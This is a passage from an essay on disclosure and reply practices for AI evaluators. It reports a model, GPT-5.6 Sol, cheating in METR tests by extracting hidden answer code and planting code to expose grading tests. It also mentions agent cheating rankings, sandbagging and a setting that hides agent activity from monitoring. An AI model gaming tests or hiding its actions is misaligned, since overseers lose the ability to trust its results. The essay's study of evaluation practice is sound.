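A change to a hosted model can reach all its users immediately, so they don't need the extra 30 days that Project Zero allows for installing a fix. The exceptions are businesses that have stayed on an older version and users of open-weight models, who run their own copies. The developer of an open-weight model can release a safer version but can't recall the old one, so anyone who wants to exploit the flaw can keep using the old version.

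The largest difference is in what happens at the deadline. Google Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw barely helps attackers in the short term, because its reports usually describe only one part of an attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably find a flaw of their own. This argument fails for a jailbreak that is just a paragraph of text, because pasting it into a chatbot takes no skill.

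An evaluator can keep the pressure of a deadline without publishing the text of the attack. On the due date, it can announce that the attack exists, what it made the model do, how often it worked and how the developer responded. Readers would then have to trust the evaluator, and the developer could object that nobody can check the finding. The evaluator can therefore give the full attack to another competent tester, such as the UK AI Security Institute, and publish whether that tester reproduced it.

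### One flaw, several developers

A flaw in a shared technology can affect many unrelated companies. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI assistants to other computer systems. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reported that the security firm Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built around the protocol, including some from Amazon Web Services. The firm said that vendors had fixed the five flaws it had made public, while many of those it had reported privately remained unfixed. This fits the pattern Arora and colleagues found, although Alt Security may have published those five because the fixes were ready.

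Jailbreaks make the problem harder, because models from competing developers can share a weakness without sharing any code. If an evaluator tells only one developer, and that developer fixes its model and publishes an account of the repair, every other model with the same weakness is exposed. The evaluator should first try the attack on the other leading models, as far as their terms of use allow. It should then tell all the affected developers on the same day and give them the same publication date. That date has to be firm, because otherwise the slowest developer will delay publication for everyone.

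Project Zero generally refuses to send its reports to anyone except the vendor responsible for the fix, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. A reasonable compromise for AI is to give the working attack only to developers that can repair an affected model. Companies that build products on those models would get a warning without technical details, much like Project Zero's one-week notices. A coordinator could do this better than most evaluators, since it can keep contacts at every developer and doesn't sell rankings.

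### Which findings justify a delay

A poor safety grade is not a vulnerability. When Gray Swan ranked Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash last for cheating, the ranking gave criminals nothing they could use, but customers could use it immediately to choose a different model. A 90-day embargo would have kept it from those customers and benefited only Google's sales. Developers have an interest in blurring this distinction, because an evaluator that agrees to treat every bad result as a security flaw will publish all of its bad results late.

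An evaluator should delay publishing a detail only if both of these conditions hold:

- the detail would help somebody cause serious harm that they couldn't easily cause without it;
- somebody can use the extra time to reduce that harm.

If publishing the details of a flaw wouldn't help anyone cause harm, the evaluator should publish them as soon as the work is ready. Embarrassment, lost sales and a lower share price don't count as harm. If the details are dangerous and nobody can repair the flaw, waiting achieves nothing, so the evaluator should publish the result immediately and permanently withhold the details. The evaluator should judge each detail separately, because most findings contain something safe to publish.

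| Finding | Publish when ready | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| A model cheats or gives false medical advice more often than its competitors | The rates, the method and examples | Nothing, apart from tasks kept secret for future tests |
| One pattern of attack defeats a model's safeguards | That it exists and how serious it is | The working text, for as long as it works on a model in use |
| A setting hides an AI agent's activity from the company's monitoring | That the monitoring has a serious gap | The setting, until the company fixes it or the deadline passes |
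| A model gives expert help with making a weapon | The level of help, compared with other sources | The dangerous answers, permanently |
| Criminals are already using a flaw | A warning and any steps users can take | Details that would help more criminals, for about seven days |

Even publishing a grade can be dangerous, because criminals can use a ranking of safeguards to choose which model to try first. But they can discover the same thing by trying a few models in an afternoon. Customers and governments gain more from the ranking than criminals do, because they can't easily repeat a careful comparison themselves. An evaluator can reduce the risk by publishing an overall score and leaving out which kinds of dangerous request succeeded most often.

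For serious flaws in a hosted model, 30 days is a sensible starting point. Anthropic considers 30 days long enough for engineers at other companies, who also have to get an update onto their users' machines. When METR found bugs in Anthropic's monitoring, Anthropic fixed one of them within a day. An evaluator could allow more time for a flaw that requires retraining, provided the developer commits to a date. The evaluator should announce its deadline policy before it finds any flaws, so that no developer can accuse it of inventing the policy for that case.

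### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic accused Cathedral, a security firm, of failing to follow disclosure rules. Cathedral, which sells AI security tools to government and business, was a few months old and had been founded by four former employees of the US Department of Government Efficiency. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), Cathedral had tested Anthropic under a programme that lets outside researchers look for and report flaws. The Washington Post reviewed a draft of Cathedral's findings and published the story on 26 October.

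Anthropic and Cathedral agree that Cathedral's AI agents got into some of Anthropic's internal business systems. Cathedral says this took less than 12 hours, and that its agents reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. In its draft report, quoted in Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026), Cathedral called the result a wake-up call for every company in the United States, because the weaknesses were in ordinary business software. It says it accessed as little data as possible, following best practice in security research.

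Anthropic says that Cathedral's agents reached a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic account records, but not customers' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relayed Anthropic's more serious charges that Cathedral had not fully followed the programme's rules, had not truthfully described everything it did inside the systems, and had exaggerated what the findings meant for national security.

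Alex Stamos, who reviewed the report at the Post's invitation, thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better. He is head of security at Cognition, which, like Anthropic, sells an AI programming agent. His view supports Cathedral on the flaw but doesn't settle whether Cathedral obeyed the rules.

The timing of publication seems to have mattered little. Anthropic had closed the route into its systems, and it switched the affected software back on only after the suppliers had confirmed their repairs. Chowdhary noted that nobody had publicly named the suppliers or the specific flaws. The argument was about what the testers did and how they interpreted it. A developer can fairly require testers to stay within an agreed scope and report everything they did, but it shouldn't use the same rules to govern what they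 conclude. The complaint about exaggeration therefore belongs in a public reply, where readers can weigh it against Cathedral's interest in selling security tools.

The charge that Cathedral gave an incomplete account is more serious, because a company that doesn't know what an intruder touched can't be sure it has repaired the damage. Neither side has published evidence that would let outsiders judge the charge. AI agents make such disputes more likely because they can take thousands of actions unwatched, and the people running them may not know about every one. A tester that uses agents should record every action automatically, set limits the agents can't override, and stop them once they have shown that access is possible. It should save a dated copy of the programme's rules before it starts and send the developer the complete log with its report. If the two sides still disagree, a third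 party can compare the log with the developer's records.

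## Showing the developer the findings before publication

Most findings can't help a criminal, so the evaluator has no safety reason to hold them back. It may still give the developer a right of reply before publication, in case the findings contain a mistake.

The evaluator has to decide what to send the developer, who there should receive it, how long they have to respond, which parts they may contest, and where their response will appear. These decisions determine how much influence the developer has over the report. An engineer who gets a table of scores and a week to look for errors can do little except correct the table, but a communications department invited to comment freely on the whole report can dispute its wording throughout.

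### Stiftung Warentest's letter to manufacturers

Before it publishes a test, Stiftung Warentest sends each manufacturer a letter it calls supplier pre-information. The federation of German industry describes the rules in a guide for the industry experts who advise the foundation (BDI, 2009). The letter gives the main measurements behind the rating of the manufacturer's own product and, where possible, the serial number and production date of the tested unit. A German standard for product testing, DIN 66054, requires this step because the laboratory may have made a mistake or the unit may have been faulty.

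According to BDI's *Industrievertretung in der Stiftung Warentest*, a collection of advice for companies, the letter tells manufacturers what the laboratory measured but not how the foundation graded it. The foundation grades each property from 0.5, the best, to 5.5, then weights the grades and combines them into an overall verdict. It can also mark down the whole product for one serious failing, such as poor safety. BDI points out that the choice of weights is partly subjective, so a manufacturer that saw a bad grade early would have good reason to contest them. With only the measurements, it can still point out laboratory errors, such as a misread temperature, but it can't bargain over a verdict it hasn't seen.

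A manufacturer could still estimate its grade, because the foundation also sends it the test programme and the main principles of grading. The ranking would be much harder to work out, because each company receives only its own data and the foundation doesn't allow companies to exchange them.

The foundation hears most arguments about method before it has any results. A panel of three to ten experts, drawn from consumer groups, industry and neutral specialists, receives a draft of the test programme at least two weeks before it meets. The foundation makes the final decision, but it must record its reasons in writing if it departs in an important respect from the majority's view or from official standards. Objections raised at this stage are more credible because they can't be reactions to a bad grade.

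DIN 66054 gives manufacturers a "reasonable period" to respond to their measurements, not a set number of days. They must object in writing by the foundation's deadline. An objection can lead the foundation to repeat a measurement and correct the result. In BDI's experience, the foundation responds openly and constructively when a company rightly accuses it of a mistake. This is good evidence of fairness, because BDI represents the companies that receive the grades, but a count of how many objections led to corrections would be better.

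The check works only if the letter is complete. BDI urges its experts to insist on measured values, because a company can't recognise a freak result from a general description. Tests that depend on human senses are harder to check, so for technical goods the foundation agreed to take measurements alongside them and include these in the letter. BDI also advises companies with a bad grade to ask whether the laboratory made an error that the letter didn't reveal. If companies keep finding such errors after publication, the letter doesn't contain enough information.

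Companies that ask get the finished article one day before the magazine goes on sale. BDI advises them to have their press, quality and sales staff ready. After publication they can inspect the foundation's expert reports, and some months later they can buy back the tested samples and examine them. The foundation therefore shares its measurements while it can still correct them, but withholds the verdict until companies have almost no time to lobby against it.

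This is routine. Stiftung Warentest's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2023* (2023), counts 133 product tests that year, many of them covering a dozen or more products. Other German testers do something similar. The motoring club ADAC, for example, sends its most important results to the providers it has tested and treats their comments as a form of quality control.

The German letter is private and meant to correct the test. Britain's Which? lets companies reply more publicly, commonly printing their statements in its reports on investigations. Readers then hear both sides, but a printed statement may contain only a promise that the company takes safety seriously. An evaluator can invite both kinds of reply, as long as it doesn't treat a press statement as a check of its data.

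### Printing the answer beside the finding

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sends the audited agency a draft report and usually allows between 7 and 30 days for comments. GAO corrects any mistakes, prints the agency's letter in the published report, and adds its own response to the points it disputes. The agency can get more than 30 days only by showing that the extra time is necessary and likely to make the report more accurate. GAO can't delay the report because the agency hasn't answered in time. GAO has an advantage over AI evaluators, because federal law gives it access to agencies' records, and an agency that dislikes one report can't decline the next audit.

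AI evaluators could copy the practice of printing the developer's letter next to a technical response without any legal powers. A developer that knows this will happen has a reason to leave out its weakest objections. Readers also learn which findings the developer didn't contest, though they shouldn't assume that it accepts them. The evaluator should set a word limit in advance and mark any claim in the letter that it couldn't check.

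### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR used a longer process for a review it published in May 2026. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR examined whether the evidence supported this conclusion, so most of its findings were judgements about an argument. A letter containing only measurements would have left most of them out.

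METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the process in an appendix. METR began work on 6 March and sent Anthropic an itemised list of disagreements on 25 March. It sent a draft of the review on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April, and published both versions on 8 May.

The list let Anthropic respond to each point before METR had written its full argument. METR also rated how serious each disagreement was. Without such ratings, a developer could answer eight small complaints, ignore the two important ones, and claim to have addressed most of the review. The ratings also help readers, because listing every flaw without rating it can make a sound report look hopeless.

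One of the issues METR rated as significant was a counting mistake. Anthropic had surveyed people who used its model internally, and one of the sixteen respondents left a question blank. Anthropic's summary counted the blank as a negative answer. The effect on the statistics was probably small. If nobody answered yes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of all similar staff who would say yes is about 17% with sixteen answers and about 18% with fifteen.

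The mistake still deserved its rating because outsiders can't repeat a survey of Anthropic's staff and depend on the company to report the answers correctly. A right of reply is also most useful for this kind of finding, because Anthropic could check the original answers and either confirm the mistake or show that METR was wrong.

Anthropic could reply to METR's other objections, but a recount wouldn't settle who was right. METR thought the survey results were weak evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the wording could have influenced the answers. Its own earlier research had shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic's argument had a gap, because AI might greatly speed up AI research long before it could do all of it.

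METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed had it relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. By the time of the review, METR had run its own evaluations, and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. Anthropic could therefore have truthfully said that METR shared its conclusion, without mentioning that METR found Anthropic's case for it inadequate. An evaluator with a mixed verdict like this should put both halves in one sentence, which makes it harder to quote only the convenient one.

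### Why METR published two versions

Anthropic planned to revise its risk report, so METR published reviews of both the original and the revision and explained the differences in an appendix. Reviewing only the original would have meant criticising some passages that Anthropic was about to change, and reviewing only the revision might have left readers unaware of what had been wrong. METR recommended the original review because it covered the report as METR had received it. In the updated review, METR still concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its case.

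METR had done the same a little earlier with another Anthropic report, on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work or otherwise act against its developers' wishes. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the version dated 11 February, and a second review covers a version METR received on 3 March. METR again told readers to prefer the first review.

Evaluators who publish both their original review and a revised one prevent developers from misusing the right of reply. If only the revised review were published, a developer could submit a careless safety argument, wait for outsiders to find the holes, fill them, and then publish the result with a favourable review. The developer should still get credit for its changes, and the revised review provides it.

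The method's weakness is that the evaluator may assess changes the developer hasn't yet published, as METR did in its updated reviews for Anthropic. METR expected the public text to have the same content, though perhaps not the same wording, and promised another review if any difference materially affected its opinions. A developer could still take months to publish the changes or quietly drop one. The evaluator should therefore print the date by which the developer has promised to publish them, and check the public text after that date.

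Anthropic also held a general veto over the review of its automated-research argument, which goes beyond a right of reply. It made no redactions, and METR published an unfavourable verdict on its evidence. This shows that Anthropic was willing to tolerate serious criticism, at least when the reviewer agreed that the risk was low. But an evaluator reads comments differently when they come from someone who can stop the report. METR could have had the same exchange, with the same list and drafts, under a contract without the veto.

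### A benchmark that gave nobody a reply

Stenstrom and colleagues, who tested eleven AI systems on office tasks, state that they didn't consult any vendor about the method, notify any vendor before the runs or the paper, or offer a chance to reply before publication. The vendors therefore had no opportunity to delay or soften the paper. The team accepted no free or discounted use from vendors, and their employer, Iterate.ai, paid the full $245.99.

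However, Iterate.ai sells AI systems to businesses, and some of the ranked systems belong to its competitors. The researchers also keep their tasks secret so that nobody can train a model on them, and they acknowledge that readers can't check the results. A reply from the vendors would have been especially useful here because it could have provided some outside scrutiny.

The benchmark requires answers in a strict format, and the researchers note that a more lenient program could have recovered 23 of 24 failed answers from the GLM system. If its developer had seen the findings before publication, it would surely have argued that a misplaced bracket isn't a failure of reasoning. The researchers' reasonable response is that a business whose software needs the strict format can't use the answer either. Printing the objection and the response together would have let buyers decide which mattered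 more to them.

The researchers could have kept the tasks secret and still invited replies by sending each company its scores, the settings, the error messages and a count of each type of failure. They deserve credit for stating plainly that they gave no notice, but this disclosure doesn't correct any mistakes that notice might have caught.

### What a reply is worth

A right of reply can catch errors, which helps everyone who relies on the finding. It also weakens later complaints from the developer, which can't credibly say nobody asked if it had two weeks to examine its scores. If it objects only after publication, readers will wonder why it waited. The evaluator benefits even if the developer never replies, provided the evaluator can show what it sent and when.

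A developer's reply doesn't prove that the finding is right. The developer may miss an error, or notice one that works in its favour and say nothing. If the evaluator's grading program accepts some wrong answers, for example, the developer has little reason to report it. An evaluator who relies on these replies will therefore tend to correct mistakes that make a product look bad and leave those that make it look good. A comparison of several products could become less fair after each developer has checked its own scores. The evaluator should recheck a random sample of passes as carefully as it rechecks the failures that developers dispute.

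Critics of prior review also worry about delay. The developer may ask for another week, then a meeting, then time to run its own tests. Even if each request is reasonable, the report may come out after customers have moved to the next model. METR's nine weeks were long in a field where companies release new models every few months, although Opus 4.6 was already on sale and METR used the time to consider new evidence. Readers can spot this problem if the evaluator publishes the dates of its draft, the developer's reply and any extension. An extension was probably worthwhile if it led to a corrected number, but probably not if it led to no changes.

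Pressure is harder to see. A developer can remind the evaluator of their good relationship, object to the tone, or suggest that a harsh report will make future access difficult. The evaluator may then soften a sentence even though they can't identify a factual error in it. Comparing the draft with the published report would reveal the change, but readers normally can't do this, as with METR's edits after OpenAI commented on the Hugging Face investigation.

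An evaluator can protect itself by saving a dated copy of the draft before anyone outside sees it. It should accept comments only in writing and record what it changed in response to each. The published report can then list factual corrections, removals for confidentiality, and changes to conclusions or tone. If the evaluator would be embarrassed to explain a change, it should restore the original wording.

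Seeing a report early also gives the developer time to prepare a rebuttal. The developer might publish a favourable account a day before the report, so that journalists first see the finding as one side of a dispute. It might also announce a fix and present the report as old news. Readers can spot this when a company's statement answers criticisms that nobody has published yet. Preparing a reply isn't always harmful, since an informed reply on the first day is more useful than a vague one, but it is harmful when the developer uses its early copy to respond before the evaluator publishes.

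Stiftung Warentest reduces this risk by withholding the article until the day before publication. It also has a strong reputation. BDI warns companies that the public trusts the foundation more than it trusts manufacturers, especially those defending themselves, and that it may be wiser not to contest a bad grade than to draw more attention to it. A new AI evaluator can't count on having such a reputation. It should agree with the developer that neither side will publish before a certain hour, and reserve the right to release its report immediately if the developer breaks the agreement.

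These problems are good reasons to limit the developer's reply, but not to abolish it. An evaluator that skips this step avoids delay and pressure, but its errors come out after publication, when the developer has a strong incentive to exaggerate them.

### What to send an AI developer

The German letter is the best starting point for a test of a model's performance. The evaluator should send the evidence that the developer can check, but not its verdict. Along with the scores, an AI developer needs details of the harness and of how the evaluator graded the answers, because the scores depend on both.

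| Send | What the developer can check |
|---|---|
| Model version, host, dates and settings | Whether the evaluator tested the intended system |
| Scores, number of attempts and error messages | Whether a limit or an outage caused some failures |
| Examples of failed answers, with the reasons for failing them | Whether the grading was correct |
| Factual statements about the company | Whether they are accurate, and whether any are confidential |

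The evaluator should choose the examples at random, since the developer could learn little about the overall grading from only the worst failures. It should leave out competitors' results, the final ranking and any tasks it wants to use again. If showing a failed answer would reveal a secret task, the evaluator can write a similar task to show instead or ask an outside expert to check the original.

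When reviewing a safety argument, the evaluator needs to send the developer different material, because the conclusions are the main thing to discuss. METR's itemised list works well here. The evaluator can list each disagreement with its severity and the passage it concerns, and ask the developer to point to evidence the evaluator overlooked. The developer may dispute the conclusion in its printed reply, but the evaluator shouldn't negotiate over the wording.

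One week is enough for a developer to review a set of scores, and METR gave companies that long to comment on its *Frontier Risk Report*. A long review may need two weeks. In a comparison, every developer should get the same material on the same day and the same amount of time to respond, including developers that have no relationship with the evaluator. The evaluator should write to a named technical contact and let that person decide which colleagues need to see the material. Lawyers may have to check for confidential information, but they can do so within the same period.

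The evaluator should grant an extension only if the developer identifies a specific possible error and explains how it will check whether the error is real. The evaluator can then delay the affected result and publish the others on time. If the error is confirmed, the evaluator should check its results for every other system it tested, because a fault in a shared harness may have affected them all.

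In a few situations, the evaluator should publish first and invite a reply afterwards. One is when it has evidence that people are already being hurt and need a warning sooner than a week. Another is when the developer has used an earlier draft to publish its own version first. Separate deadlines apply to the disclosure of dangerous flaws.

If the developer never answers, the evaluator should publish on the planned date and state when it sent the findings, to which department, and what it asked. The evaluator can still add a late reply to the online report, with the date it arrived.

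## Settling disputes over method

A developer may accept every number in an evaluator's findings and still object to how the evaluator produced them. Only some of these objections have a factual answer, so the evaluator first has to work out what the developer is disputing.

The simplest disputes are about whether the evaluator ran the test correctly. The model may have lost its connection halfway through a task, or the scoring program may have rejected right answers. The two sides can settle such disputes by reading the logs and repeating the affected runs. METR (2026), for example, found that its scoring code had marked some correct answers wrong because they contained spaces or line breaks, and it rescored those runs.

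A test can run perfectly and still not measure what the evaluator claims. BDI warns that laboratory methods can be objective but unsuitable for comparing 15 to 25 products in a way that helps shoppers. *How to game the METR plot* raises a similar objection to METR's measure of AI progress. Much of the progress in 2025 was on tasks that take a person between one and four hours, but METR's original set had only 14 tasks of that length. Rerunning those 14 tasks wouldn't answer the objection, so the evaluator has to add tasks, as METR has since done, or make a narrower claim.

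The hardest disputes are over which of several defensible methods to use, such as how much noise should count in a washing machine's grade, or whether every AI model should be tested with the same harness. No experiment can show which choice is right. The evaluator can only choose before anyone knows who will benefit, explain its reasons, and show how much the result would change under the main alternative.

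Both sides can gain by mislabelling a dispute. A developer may describe a method it dislikes as an error, and an evaluator may dismiss a real error as a difference of opinion. It helps to ask the developer which runs went wrong and what a correct run would have looked like. If the developer can't name any, it is probably objecting to the evaluator's claim or choice of method.

### OpenAI's playbook

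In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to say what kind of claim they are making, because each kind needs a different harness. The first two columns below summarise its advice, and the third gives an objection a developer could fairly raise.

| Claim | Setup | Fair objection |
|---|---|---|
| A model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably use | The harness or budget was too weak |
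| One model does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance | One model had better conditions |
| A model's safeguards withstand misuse | The strongest attack that the relevant attackers could credibly make | Those attackers don't have the skill or money for this attack |

Evaluators can rule out some objections by stating exactly what they claim. If an evaluator claims only that one model beat another under equal conditions, neither developer can fairly object that the test didn't measure the best its model could do.

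The playbook doesn't cover tests of misalignment, which check whether a model tends to act against its developer's or user's wishes. OpenAI says more work is needed on how harnesses affect those tests. This is a large gap because it leaves out rankings such as Gray Swan's, which measure how often agents cheat.

OpenAI also lists five problems that evaluators should check for in every evaluation. Reward hacking and contamination raise a score. Contamination means the model saw the tasks or answers in training or could look them up during the test. Refusals and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly, lower a score. Broken tasks can lower or raise it, because a task may lack a file the model needs or leave the answer where the model can find it. The evaluator should report how many cases it confirmed and how they changed the result. A developer can then dispute particular cases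 instead of the method in general.

OpenAI suggests handling disputes about budgets by reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attack on a model's safeguards costs $15 per attempt and works 2% of the time, each success costs $750 on average. Readers can then judge whether a criminal would pay $750, even if the developer calls a 2% success rate negligible.

### Testing a model in its developer's harness

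The playbook's most contentious request is that evaluators measuring the capabilities of OpenAI's models run at least a baseline in Codex, OpenAI's harness for programming agents. OpenAI's best argument is that a weak harness understates what a model can do. GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's hacking exercises when the harness used compaction, which condenses a long conversation while keeping the important parts. An evaluator that left out compaction might wrongly reassure people about a dangerous ability. Many customers also use Codex, so results from a test without it may not apply to the product they have.

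If evaluators used Codex as the harness, OpenAI would supply part of the software used to test its own models. It could tune Codex for well-known tests or change it between evaluations. OpenAI also suggests Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents from different companies, which could favour its own models. The command-line version of Codex is open source, so outsiders can inspect it, but inspection doesn't remove the advantage OpenAI's models get from a harness built around them.

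METR tested whether the companies' harnesses draw out more ability than its own defaults, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, several copies of the model propose actions and others rate them. METR compared GPT-5's results in Triframe and in Codex, and Claude Opus 4.5's in ReAct and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It then resampled the results many times, a method called bootstrapping, to see how often each harness did better. Claude Code did better than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex did better than Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

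METR looked for technical faults in the tasks where the companies' harnesses did much worse than its own, a check that mostly favoured the companies. It also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, which barely changed the preliminary result. GPT-5 often ended a run in Codex by offering more help, although no user was present, perhaps because people normally check on Codex as it works. METR acknowledged that its versions of both harnesses were still rough, and that a model trained specially for Codex might have done better in it.

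This evidence shows that an evaluator shouldn't assume a developer's harness is the strongest available. It covers two older models, so Codex may still help in other cases. OpenAI's request is reasonable if the evaluator uses Codex as one of at least two harnesses and fixes the version and settings before seeing any results.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gave every model the same simple harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

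OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of this to the harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves when the record of play grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old moves. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI recommended that people comparing models rely on tests with these settings.

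This was a good objection because it named specific settings and showed how much they mattered. But ARC Prize had deliberately chosen a plain harness to compare models under equal conditions, so the choice wasn't a mistake. Two months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the new model's results in two harnesses. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% in the "Provider Adapter", which lets a model use the memory features its developer designed. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score, with clear labels.

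The headline figures came from running the standard harness at the "max" reasoning setting and the adapter at "high". Both were also run at matching settings.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The choice of harness therefore mattered most when the model reasoned little. The adapter also has a drawback for the evaluator, because ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the adapter carries forward.

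Publishing both scores didn't stop people from emphasizing one over the other. The opening of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gave only the 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* drew attention to the lower score, 62.7%, which ARC Prize had published on launch day. That headline is also misleading, because the lower score came from a harness too.

### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

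Results from the same harness can differ greatly depending on how the evaluator counts cheating. METR's main measure of ability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, runs the model six times on each task, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

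GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
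| Leave out those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

How an evaluator counts cheating can change a model's estimated time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, with four legitimate successes, four failures and two cheats. Its success rate is 40% if the cheats count as failures, 50% if the evaluator leaves them out, and 60% if they count as successes. The time horizon is probably below 16 hours in the first case and probably above 16 hours in the last. When there are few longer tasks to constrain the curve, a small change in the success rate can change the estimate a lot.

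Each way of scoring runs in which a model cheats has a drawback. The model might have solved the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability. Counting it as success treats a flaw in the test as skill. Excluding the runs, which seems neutral, left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

METR considered none of the three figures robust because the result depended too heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, and even the lowest estimate had a wide interval. METR regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and two of the estimates and much of the interval around the third exceed that limit. It also noted that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

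METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than other leading models at software and research tasks. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. A sceptic could object that OpenAI supplied this evidence and that the report needed OpenAI's approval under the contract. By publishing all three estimates, METR at least showed readers why it needed other evidence.

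GPT-5.4 was an easier case. Excluding reward hacking roughly halved its time horizon, from about 13 hours to about 6, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of more than 20. An evaluator could use the lower figure for GPT-5.4 and report the correction, but for GPT-5.6 Sol it would be better to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. METR has several people review suspicious runs, but reviewers can't tell from a cheating attempt what the model would have done without the loophole.

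### Hearing industry before the test

Stiftung Warentest discusses disputes over method in its advisory boards, where outside experts comment on each draft test programme, which products to include and what the article might say. BDI describes several rules that limit the influence of any one company. Experts from industry must speak for their trade, not their employer, and shouldn't agree on positions before the meeting. They must keep the plans secret until publication, though they may consult specialists who promise to do the same.

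If the foundation later departs from the finished programme in an important way, it has to tell the board and every company whose product it is testing, and may call another meeting. The same applies if it adds a penalty that the board didn't discuss and that would affect most products' grades.

These meetings are most useful for questions with no correct answer, because they take place before any manufacturer has a grade to defend. BDI notes that consumers weigh a product's properties differently from the foundation and from one another, so no set of weights will suit everyone. German courts generally let the foundation choose any defensible method.

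Industry can also use its access to apply pressure. BDI encourages its experts to suggest wording for the results, and tells companies with bad grades that mentioning the economic consequences can help. Lost sales don't affect whether the foundation measured a product correctly, so the foundation should ignore this argument.

### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

OpenAI asked outsiders for similar criticism in 2025, before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. It planned to fine-tune the model for dangerous uses to find out how far a criminal could get by doing the same. METR (2025) and others reviewed a draft of the method and early results from a different model, o4-mini, which let them suggest changes before OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b.

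METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. One concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in biology procedures. OpenAI's earlier o3 model had beaten the expert level on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so this test might determine whether a new model counted as highly dangerous. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance. OpenAI fixed the problems and tested all the models again. At METR's suggestion, it also added training data that more closely resembled the test.

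In the model card, OpenAI listed the recommendations it had adopted and those it had rejected. It counted nine as adopted, while METR's summary adds up to eight. The difference may be a request for clear criteria for rating a model's capability as "High", which METR considered only partly met. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but didn't reveal the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Fixing a threshold in advance is meant to stop a tester from moving it after seeing the result, but outsiders can't check this if they don't know the threshold.

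OpenAI had much more control over this review than manufacturers have over Stiftung Warentest's plans. The foundation consults industry but makes the final decisions itself, whereas here the developer made them after hearing from outsiders. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and didn't ask METR whether it should release the model. It also had METR remove a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft, which it regarded as confidential. METR said its conclusions didn't change, but readers lost evidence of how OpenAI had responded to criticism.

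Even so, the review improved the experiments. Repairing ProtocolQA before the final tests was more useful than arguing about its flaws afterwards.

### Consumer Reports and the MacBook battery

Some faults appear only after testing begins. In December 2016, Consumer Reports found that the battery life of Apple's new MacBook Pro laptops varied from 3.75 to 19.5 hours on a charge. It gave the laptops low overall scores despite their good displays and performance. Consumer Reports (2017) says it bought the laptops in shops and tested them with the same procedure as hundreds of others.

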